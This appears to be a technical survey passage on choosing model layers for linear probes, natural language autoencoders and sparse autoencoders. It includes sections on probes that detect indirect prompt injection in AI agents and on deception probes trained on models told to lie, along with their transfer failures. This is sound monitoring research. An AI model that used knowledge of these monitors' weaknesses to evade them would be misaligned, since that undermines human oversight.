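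Acharya and colleagues came across a striking example while developing their method. With only about 100 different words and a random split into training and test data, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the most frequent letter with perfect accuracy, and its best layer was layer 2. When they made sure that no test word appeared in the training data, accuracy fell to 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the commonest answer. The early peak came from memorisation. With a pool of 6,000 words, the probe reached 0.845 on new words, so the information was there, but the small dataset could not have shown it. (The two versions differed in other ways too, so the size of the pool may not explain the whole difference.)

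Using different words for training and testing makes a random-label control less informative, because memorised labels don't help with new words. Acharya and colleagues instead relied on their baseline of simple facts about each word.

A control with random labels cannot detect that a probe has learned a real property other than the intended one. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave after instructions to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on those examples and 0.998 on the actual lies. It was probably detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, so a sweep with these labels would find the best layer for detecting that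 instead of lying itself.

The probe should also be weak. A probe with a hidden layer could solve the XOR example one layer earlier than a linear probe, and a stronger one could compute the answer from still earlier activations. A probe with unlimited capacity and training data would have a nearly flat curve from the layer where information from the necessary words reaches the token, so it would give no reason to prefer any later layer.

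### The case for 60% depth

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, propose 60% as a default depth for language models. They tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged each text's token vectors and trained a logistic regression on the averages. They did this at each layer and at eight points inside each layer, which took more than 54,000 probe evaluations.

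The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with an average of 60%. In all but one model, the best point within the layer was the MLP's input, which is the output of the second normalisation. Compared with reading the last layer's residual stream, reading this vector at 60% depth raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, with a mean gain of 2.4. Choosing the best layer and point separately for each model would have raised the mean gain to about 2.9 points.

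Most of the gain depends on where in the block the vector is read. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth gave a mean gain of only about 0.5 points over the last layer, and the smallest Llama model lost 1.1 points. Even the best residual-stream layer for each model recovered just 39% of the largest possible gain, compared with 86% for the normalised vector at a fixed 60% depth. Most interpretability tools read the residual stream, so for them the evidence for the 60% rule is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

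The normalised vector may do better because normalisation gives all the tokens' vectors a similar length, so a few very long ones cannot dominate the average. If so, normalising the residual stream before averaging could give much of the same benefit, which would be easy to test.

Odonnat and colleagues chose the depth and the point after seeing the test results of the same nine models. Using one rule for all nine leaves little room for overfitting, but the 86% is probably still somewhat optimistic for a new model. It is also an average over many tasks, and the rule did not improve on the last layer in 22% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

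Applying the rule as intended requires the same layer numbering and rounding. Odonnat and colleagues number the layers from zero and round 0.6 × (L − 1) down, where L is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model this gives layer 18, which is the 19th block.

### Prompt injection: peaks from layer 2 to layer 92

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that no depth was best for all models. They studied indirect prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in an email, a web page or other material that an AI agent reads while it works. Their probe had to tell from one activation, taken just before the agent responded, whether the latest material contained such an attack.

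They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained a linear probe at each layer on eight combinations of task type, attack and system prompt. They then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new, with roughly 23,000 to 43,000 test points per model. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, at very different depths:

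| Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% |

None of the eight peaks is between 50% and 70% depth, but a probe at 60% can still score almost as well as one at the peak. Dong and colleagues found a broad plateau of high-scoring layers in some models and a narrow region in others. In Qwen3-8B, which has a plateau, the best layer scored 0.976, and probes at layers 12, 18 and 24 (33%, 50% and 67% depth) scored 0.966 to 0.972 after slightly longer training. A probe at 60% depth would probably have scored less than 0.01 below the best layer.

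At one of the token positions that Dong and colleagues tried, the best layer of Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.926, while the average over all its layers was 0.718. At the same position in Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.948. Choosing a layer without testing it is therefore fairly safe in Qwen3-8B but risky in Qwen3.5-9B, and you couldn't predict this difference from the models' names or sizes.

The best layer also changed when Dong and colleagues varied the details of the measurement. In Qwen3-8B, it was layer 34 for detecting an attack in the latest material, but layer 11 for detecting an attack anywhere in the conversation so far. In Qwen3.5-9B, it ranged from 2 to 14 across four neighbouring token positions. Before that model's chat training, its best layer was 20 rather than 2, although the prompt format was also different. A layer chosen because it worked best in a base model, or in a study with a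 slightly different label, may therefore be far from the best one.

Using a stronger probe did not even out the scores across layers. At the four layers where Dong and colleagues tried MLP probes, the MLP probes scored 0.89 to 0.95 on the new attacks, while linear probes scored 0.95 to 0.97. Training data was limited, and the MLP probes seem to have used their extra capacity to fit details of it that did not carry over to the new attacks.

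They found the peaks on the same 16 combinations they used to report the scores, so the peak scores are slightly too high. They present these scores as showing where the signal is strongest, and recommend that anyone building a monitor choose the layer using a small, separate *calibration set* of labelled examples.

### When to use which

Odonnat and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text and over many everyday classification tasks, which hides differences between individual tokens and tasks. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, looked for one property at one token. A fixed depth of about 60% is reasonable for classifying whole texts by topic or sentiment, especially if the probe can use the normalised vector. It is also a reasonable first guess when there are no labelled examples, or when one layer has to serve many properties. For a monitor that has to detect one particular property,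 a sweep is worth the effort, because linear probes take little compute and a probe on a bad layer can perform much worse.

A small calibration set is enough to rule out bad layers but not to rank good ones. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to reject a layer that scores 0.72, but not to distinguish 0.97 from 0.976. If the scores of several neighbouring layers differ by less than the error, a layer in the middle of the group is probably safer than the highest-scoring or earliest one, because a small shift in which layers score well would affect it less.

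The contents of the calibration set matter more than its size. The probes on Qwen3.5-9B did very well at almost every layer on their training data, with an average AUROC of 0.982 over all layers, but the average on new attacks at the same token position was 0.718. The calibration set should therefore contain attacks, tasks and prompts that the probe has not seen, preferably ones that resemble its eventual use.

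### Layers used for truth and deception probes

Researchers who probe for truth and deception have mostly chosen layers in the first half of the model, with some large exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio compare their layers with those that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) chose for deception and McKenzie and colleagues (2025) chose for high stakes. Both earlier teams also chose by comparing layers, but they used logistic regression. Kumar mentions work by Boxo and colleagues (2025) in which deception probes on Qwen models did best at about two-thirds depth.

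| Property | Model | Layer | Depth | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
| Deception | Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 26 | 31% | Kumar |
| Deception | Gemma 3 4B | 33 of 34 | 97% | Kumar |
| Deception | Gemma 3 12B | 23 of 48 | 48% | Kumar |
| Deception | Gemma 3 27B | 27 of 62 | 44% | Kumar |
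| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| High stakes | A 70B model | 31 of 80 | 39% | McKenzie and colleagues |

Bajwa and Poesio cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found that true and false statements become linearly separable in the early-middle layers, or later for statements with a more complex structure. This fits the XOR example.

The exact layers deserve little weight. To estimate how well the data determined the best layer, Kumar randomly resampled the examples many times and found the best layer each time. In the 4B model, 95% of the results lay between layers 1 and 32 of 34, with a median of 6. The table gives layer 33, but for the table Kumar excluded the first 30% of the layers, where the probe might mainly detect the system prompt. The 27B model's interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. All four intervals are compatible with Boxo's two-thirds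 rule, but also with almost any other rule.

Such wide intervals are not surprising, since Kumar's best probes all had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When many layers classify nearly every example correctly, one or two examples can decide which layer ranks first. A harder dataset would distinguish the layers better.

### What happens on new kinds of data

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached AUROCs of up to 1.000 on test examples like the training data. The best probe still reached 0.992 on scenarios where, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the background differed. The best score was 0.706 on role-played conversations where the answer's wording contained the lie. They fitted their probes only at the chosen layer, so this drop alone does not show whether another layer would have done better.

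Kumar tested this with three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, lies told in a role, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes often failed to transfer from one kind to another. In the 27B model, the probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on the contradicted beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive. Kumar then retrained the probes on the original data, but at the layer that was best for the new kind of deception. On average, this lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12B model and by 0.028 in the 27B model.

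Kumar concludes that the model represents the kinds of deception differently, and that the choice of layer is not the problem. This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks because the "best layer for the new kind" came from another curve with near-perfect scores, so it may have been an arbitrary choice among layers that scored about equally well. A sweep scored directly on the new data would better test whether some layer transfers well.

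When only the style of the answers changed, more varied training data helped the probe much more than a different layer did. The 27B model's probe fell to chance on answers written in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's. After Kumar added four such styles to the training data, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.983 on four other styles.

In image models, the best layer does move when the data change. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions. The best layer got earlier as the corruption got more severe. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a related 2026 study of vision transformers, reports that intermediate layers hold up better than the final ones when the new data differ strongly from the models' pretraining data.

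The best layer also seems to shift in language models. Gemma-4-31B's best layer for detecting prompt injection was 53 of 60 on the main test set. Dong and colleagues then used another language model to rewrite the attacks until they succeeded. On these rewritten attacks, the same probes did best at layer 7, with an AUROC of 0.992. Layer 53 may still have worked, because when many layers score about the same, a small change in scores can move the best layer a long way.

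They also translated the AgentDojo tasks into Chinese and tested whether probes on Qwen3-8B transferred between the two languages. Probes trained on English did best on Chinese at layer 2 and were less stable in the middle layers, while probes trained on Chinese still did well on English in the later layers. Layers 23 to 26 were the strongest when both directions of transfer were considered together. At layer 25, the English probe scored 0.940 on Chinese and the Chinese probe scored 0.953 on English. For a monitor that has to work in both languages, layer 25 is a better choice than the best layer for either direction alone.

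## Comparing reconstruction scores between layers

Linear probes need labelled examples, but SAEs and NLAs can be scored without them, by how well they rebuild the activation. This score, the FVE, compares the error with how much the activations vary at that layer. Because that variation changes with depth, an FVE of 0.7 can mean quite different things at an early layer and at a late one. If SAEs or NLAs are trained at several layers, the layer with the highest FVE may therefore not be the best one to choose.

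### FVE for activations of unit length

Let h be an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the mean activation at the layer. Then

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over a large sample of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, which makes the denominator easy to calculate. Multiplying out the square gives E‖h‖² − 2E[h]·h̄ + ‖h̄‖². The first term is 1 and E[h] is h̄, so

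E‖h − h̄‖² = 1 − ‖h̄‖²

The length of the mean measures how much the activations point in the same direction. If they point equally in all directions, the mean has a length near 0 and the denominator is near 1. If they nearly all point the same way, the mean has a length near 1 and little variance is left to explain.

In the released NLAs, the AR's output also has length 1 (Lek, Xia and colleagues, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). The squared error is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. The table compares two imaginary layers where an NLA reaches the same FVE, 0.7.

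| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean activation | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Denominator | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Squared error at FVE 0.7 | 0.057 | 0.225 |
| Cosine at FVE 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average cosine of two unrelated activations | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| FVE if the AR always outputs the mean's direction | −0.05 | −0.33 |

The cosine is higher at layer A, at 0.97, partly because two unrelated activations there already have an average cosine of 0.81 (the squared length of the mean). FVE corrects for this shared part, so it is a better score than the raw cosine, but it still does not put the two layers on the same scale. The NLA has rebuilt 70% of small differences between activations at layer A and 70% of much larger ones at layer B. FVE does not measure which of these differences contain more of what the researcher wants to know.

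The score for guessing without any information about the input also differs between layers. Always predicting the mean vector gives an FVE of 0, but the mean is shorter than 1. An AR that can only output vectors of length 1 therefore scores below 0 when it guesses, and its score is even lower at layer B.

Some researchers divide by the average of ‖h‖² instead, without subtracting the mean. On that scale, the same reconstructions score 0.94 and 0.78, and a constant prediction of the mean gets 0.81 and 0.25. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the uncentred error for training and the centred FVE for evaluation. Anyone comparing published scores should check the denominator first. Estimating ‖h̄‖ takes only a few forward passes, so people who publish FVEs for several layers could publish it too.

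### When one direction has most of the variance

Suppose a layer's activations have 100 units of variance, 90 of them along a single direction. A tool that perfectly rebuilds only that direction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.90. If the direction only separates the first token of a text from all the others, the reconstruction contains almost no information about the particular text. At a layer with one unit of variance in each of 100 directions, a tool would have to rebuild 90 of them to get the same score.

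Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score accordingly. If w₁ is the share of variance along the direction with the most variance (the first principal component), then

FVE = w₁ · FVE₁ + (1 − w₁) · FVE_rest

If a tool reconstructs the first direction almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance it leaves unexplained is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the fraction of the total variance it leaves unexplained, where w₁ is the first direction's share of the total. One set of SAEs for the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained.

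They also measured w₁ at three depths of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. It was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. If an SAE rebuilt the first direction perfectly and had an FVE of 0.95, it would miss about 83% of the variance outside that direction at layer 12, and about 6% at the last layer.

### Long vectors and outlier dimensions

The residual stream also gets longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per block, or a factor of about eight over 48 blocks. A likely reason is that each block normalises its input, so a later block can outweigh old information by writing a larger vector more easily than it can cancel that information exactly. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found factors of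 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in a Pythia model and 8.8 in a Llama model over five layers. With a factor of 8.8, the same relative error produces a squared error about 77 times larger at the last of those layers than at the first, so raw squared errors from different layers are not comparable.

Dividing by the variance, as FVE does, corrects for growth that affects all tokens equally, but not for a few tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest. Their length usually comes from very large values in a handful of dimensions, called *massive activations*. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the first token's vector reaches 310 times the usual length at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced the growth in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the MLP greatly enlarges the first token's vector, which had an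 ordinary length until then. The residual stream carries the result forward. Scores for unscaled activations could therefore change sharply between two neighbouring layers because of a single token.

Suppose one token in 100 has a vector of length 100 along some direction, and all the other vectors have a length of about 1. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, and everything else adds about 1, so 1% of the tokens account for 99% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position reduced w₁ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ stayed at 99.7%, presumably because other positions have massive activations too.

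*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) claims instead that massive activations add little variance because they are nearly the same for every input. Both claims can be right, because a value that is constant at the first token adds no variance to a sample of first tokens but a lot to a sample that mixes first tokens with others.

The same long vectors may partly cause the drop in prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues found in the middle layers of Pythia, because a single very long vector can dominate the eigenvalues.

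Scaling each activation to length 1 removes most of this problem, because the one token in 100 then counts no more than any other. Delisle and Tan show this for SAEs that OpenAI trained on scaled GPT-2 activations. The unexplained share outside the first direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained share when measured on the original activations, but 1.03 times when measured on the scaled ones. The 99.96% result is therefore more a warning about SAEs on raw activations than about NLAs, for which the length of the mean matters more.

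Scaling discards the vector's length, but this is probably a small loss. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the next block's computation depends far more on the direction of its input than on the length, because the input is normalised. The length still matters somewhat, since a given block changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

### Shuffled explanations and retrieval

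A simple check is to give the AR the explanation of a different activation from the same layer and compare its reconstruction with the original activation. If the score hardly falls, the explanation describes the layer in general and not the specific text that produced the activation.

We can estimate what a good NLA would score at the two layers in the table when its explanations are shuffled between texts. We assume that the AR's output always points towards the mean of the activations that fit the explanation, and that its average cosine with the original activation is c when the explanation is the right one. With a wrong explanation, the cosine is then about ‖h̄‖²/c, which is 0.83 at layer A and 0.28 at layer B. These cosines give FVEs of about −0.75 and −0.92. A clearly negative FVE after shuffling is a good sign, because it means that the explanations were specific enough to be wrong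 about other texts.

The shuffling has to stay within any groups whose differences dominate the variance. If first tokens have very long vectors, swapping their explanations with those of ordinary tokens will greatly lower the score, even if the explanations contain no information except whether the token comes first. It is safer to swap first tokens' explanations only with each other, and preferably only between texts on the same topic.

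*Retrieval* turns the reconstruction into a search query. The researcher compares ĥ with the true activation and several hundred others from the same layer, and counts how often the true one ranks near the top. In an informal test of one verbalizer on all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the criterion was a place among the best 10 of 500, which a random guess would achieve 2% of the time. Write each candidate as h_i = h̄ + d_i. Its similarity to the reconstruction is

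ĥ · h_i = ĥ · h̄ + ĥ · d_i

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. This makes retrieval easier to compare between layers than the cosine is. However, the topic alone may be enough to pick out the right activation from 490 others taken from unrelated documents. Candidates from similar texts, or from neighbouring tokens of the same text, make the test harder and more informative.

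### Putting the reconstruction back

FVE treats a unit of variance in one direction the same as a unit in any other, whether or not the model uses it. To weight errors by their effect, a researcher can replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers and measure the model's next-token loss. *SharedSAE* reports the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers:

(L_mean − L_rec) / (L_mean − L_original)

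L_mean is the loss when the mean vector replaces every activation. Suppose the original loss is 3.0. If the mean vector raises it to 8.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.5, the recovered share is (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.9.

This denominator also depends on the layer. If the mean vector only raised the loss to 5.0 at another layer, a reconstruction that increased the loss by the same 0.5 would have a recovered share of 0.75. The mean vector probably raises the loss most at layers with massive activations, because it removes the difference between the first token and the rest, which attention relies on. A mediocre reconstruction could therefore score well there. Researchers should also report the increase in loss itself, which Delisle and Tan call the *splice cost*.

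The test is harder to run with NLAs because the reconstruction has length 1, so the researcher has to restore the original length, which the explanation did not supply. Replacing every activation in a text also requires generating an explanation for every token. Even a small increase in average loss does not guarantee that the reconstructions kept everything important. For example, a belief that the conversation is a test might affect very few next-token predictions in ordinary text.

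### Rebuilding the activation from the text alone

An explanation can help the AR by quoting the input. If the AV copied the whole prompt, the AR, which is a copy of the model's early layers, could recompute the activation from it. The score would then be excellent even though the explanation was useless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their explanations are too short to copy longer contexts completely, but some do quote whole sentences.

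Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far such copying could go by training an AR to rebuild activations at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B from just the last 12 tokens of the text, without any explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA whose AV reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions and whose AR rebuilds the last one reached about 0.8. On average, its explanations contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

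Quotation alone could account for the first 0.64 of the NLA's FVE of 0.8, and the NLA removed a little under half of the error that remained. The score is therefore less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 0. The comparison does not prove that the AR relies on the quotations, and Bazzani and Mossing did not find that the copying made the NLA much worse on their evaluations.

I expect the text-only score to be much higher in early layers. At the embedding of a model like Qwen3-8B, the activation depends only on the last token, so an AR that knows this token could score 1. A few blocks later, the last few tokens may still be enough to explain most of the variance. A high FVE at an early layer is then a sign that the task is easy. Bazzani and Mossing report the baseline only at layer 24, but repeating it at other layers would take fairly little compute, because it needs no AV and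 no reinforcement learning. The baseline should use as many tokens as the explanations could quote.

### Higher scores with worse explanations

Even at a single layer, better reconstruction does not always come with more useful explanations. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds for each of four training recipes. Scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but scores on two evaluations fell. In one, Qwen had to answer a maths problem immediately with just a number, and another language model judged whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. In the other, the judge had to infer from the explanations when a piece of prose was written. Scores on two more evaluations stayed flat, while scores for finding a model's secret word and noticing an artificially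 added concept kept improving for most of the training.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction gradually replace details useful to an auditor. This is plausible because a detail that accounts for 1% of the variance can raise FVE by at most 0.01, however important it is. The J-lens directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 carry so little of the variance that an NLA could in principle miss all of them and still score 0.9.

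Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a more favourable result. Scores on their evaluations generally improved as FVE rose, although the writing got worse and the rate of false claims stayed about the same. However, their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five evaluations, even though its FVE was lower throughout than that of the NLAs for two smaller Claude models. They also mention informal experiments in which changing the form of the reward gave much better writing at the same FVE.

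Lek and colleagues proposed measuring three things separately, each with a judge model that sees only what it needs:

- *Utility* is what a reader can find out from the explanation without seeing the text, such as its topic, how it continues, or whether the model will refuse to answer.
- *Source support* is the share of the explanation's claims about the text that the text bears out.
- *Writing quality* is the number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

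When NLAs were retrained on three open models, an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these correlations are less striking than they look. Most of the rise in the index also seems to come from writing defects, which roughly doubled or more, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points. That share is still high in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, where 76% to 93% of the checked claims were unsupported or contradicted.

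Utility also improved. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. The gap between the judge's results with the right explanation and with the other text's explanation grew during training. Unexpectedly, most of this growth came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more, while the right explanation helped only a little more than before.

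False claims can survive training because they can help the AR. One text stated that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but they convey that the text was giving someone's real name. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test fits this. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims.

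### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also found a kind of information that the usual reward cannot detect. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the explanation correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so the mean of the remaining activations is still zero, and the AR's best guess is no better than before. In general, if μ(z) is the mean of all activations that fit the explanation z, the smallest expected squared error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

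2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Two explanations with the same μ(z) get the same best score, even if one of them narrows down the possibilities much more.

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the explanation. If the noisy vector lies between right and up, knowing that the original was horizontal is enough to tell that it pointed right. The AV's reward sums how well the reconstructor removes the noise over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, the explanation earns about log 2, or one bit, which is the amount of information it gives about the direction.

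| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

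Flow-NLA made fewer false claims in all three models. It was about as useful for classifying texts, though in two of the models it was slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer or refuse. The theory does not explain why Flow-NLA should be more truthful, since its reward still does not check claims against the text. Even with Flow-NLA, most of the checked claims were unsupported.

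Neither team tested these effects at different depths. All 12 of Bazzani and Mossing's runs reconstructed layer 24 of 36, although some of their AVs also read other layers. Lek and colleagues used one fixed layer per model, at 75% depth in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-3-12B. Useful information might make up more of the variance at another depth, so that more training would do less harm there, but nobody has shown this. Until someone does, FVE is best for following training at one layer and spotting failed runs. To choose between layers, researchers should compare the explanations from each layer on questions whose answers they already know.

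## Choosing layers for sparse autoencoders

An SAE works only at the layer whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. Researchers have published SAEs for every layer of some open models, so users only have to choose which ones to download and whose features to read. For other models, each additional layer requires training another SAE.

### What to retune when the layer changes

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Their SAEs turn an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and f into a reconstruction x̂:

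f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. *TopK* SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the k strongest features.

The formula is the same at every layer, and Lieberum and colleagues also used the same learning rate throughout, but the length of the activations x varied by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Longer vectors produce larger squared errors, so the same λ is weaker in comparison and the SAE will use more features. To avoid this, they divided all activations at a layer by one constant, chosen to make their mean squared length 1.

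After this scaling, values of λ transfer better between layers, but the same λ can still lead to different numbers of active features. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several SAEs with different λ at each layer. For Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead penalised deviations from a target number of active features. A comparison between layers should hold the number of active features fixed, which is easiest with TopK SAEs.

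A comparison of SAEs across layers should hold the dictionary size fixed, as the public suites mostly do. But a layer with more distinct features may need a larger dictionary to reach the same error, so if one layer's SAE does badly, it is worth trying a wider one before ruling out the layer.

Dividing by one constant does not help with the few tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen developers, left such activations out of the training data. When Delisle and Tan tested the Qwen-Scope SAEs on all tokens, the unexplained share of the variance outside the first principal component was typically 99 times the total unexplained share. Leaving out the longest 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested reduced this ratio to about 1.03. Anyone who scores an SAE suite at several layers should leave out the same kinds of tokens as its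 creators did.

### Layers covered by the public suites

| Suite | Models | Layers | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All; the widest SAEs at three depths | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 | 131,000 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | All; more sizes at four depths | 16,000 to 1 million |
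| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer mainly to support *circuit analysis*, which traces how features at one layer produce features at later ones. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *Llama Scope*. Covering every layer takes a lot of compute and storage. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the activations from a single site at one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes.

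The largest dictionaries therefore exist at only a few depths. In Gemma 2 9B these are layers 9, 20 and 31, counted from zero, or 24%, 50% and 76% of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues chose depths of 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%. Neither team claims its depths are the best, and both seem to have tried to cover the model fairly evenly.

Finding features connected to a behaviour doesn't require SAEs at every layer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs at the four selected depths, each with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one set of these SAEs, similarly recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features.

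Before these suites, companies usually trained SAEs at one layer of a large model. He et al. list Anthropic's 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which were trained on the middle layer and had up to 34 million features, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4, which were trained on a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Anthropic's researchers chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. The probing results for topic and word meaning fit this expectation, but researchers cannot test it with SAEs at a single layer.

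The Qwen suite includes all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with about 64,000 features at each. An auditor can download all of these SAEs for free but cannot look through their more than two million features, so the choice of layer still matters. In six of the seven cases, the SAEs come from the base model, which has not had chat training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat-trained versions of three Qwen3 models, including SAEs trained on the outputs of attention and the MLP.

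### Measured differences between layers

Reconstruction seems to change gradually with depth. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the unexplained variance and the increase in next-token loss against the number of active features, at roughly evenly spaced layers of the 2B and 9B models. They describe the performance as consistent and smoothly varying, so no depth stood out as one where SAEs fail. At layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found the same advantage for TopK SAEs, which rebuilt activations at least as well with about 50 active features as older SAEs did with about 150. (Their explained variance does not subtract the mean activation, so their figures are not comparable with those of Gemma Scope.)

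He and colleagues applied their SAEs for the base Llama model to the chat version and found no significant loss of quality at 31 of the 32 layers. At layer 15, for example, replacing the activations with the 128,000-feature SAE's reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. Only the SAEs for the last layer did clearly worse on the chat model. He and colleagues don't explain this, but chat training changes which tokens the model is likely to write, and that change is plausibly largest just before the output. An auditor who has only base-model SAEs should probably avoid the last layer of a chat model.

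The largest published difference between layers is in whether two training runs find the same features. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Pythia-1.4B with different random seeds and ranked each SAE's features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. In the table, *PC1 bypass* means they removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

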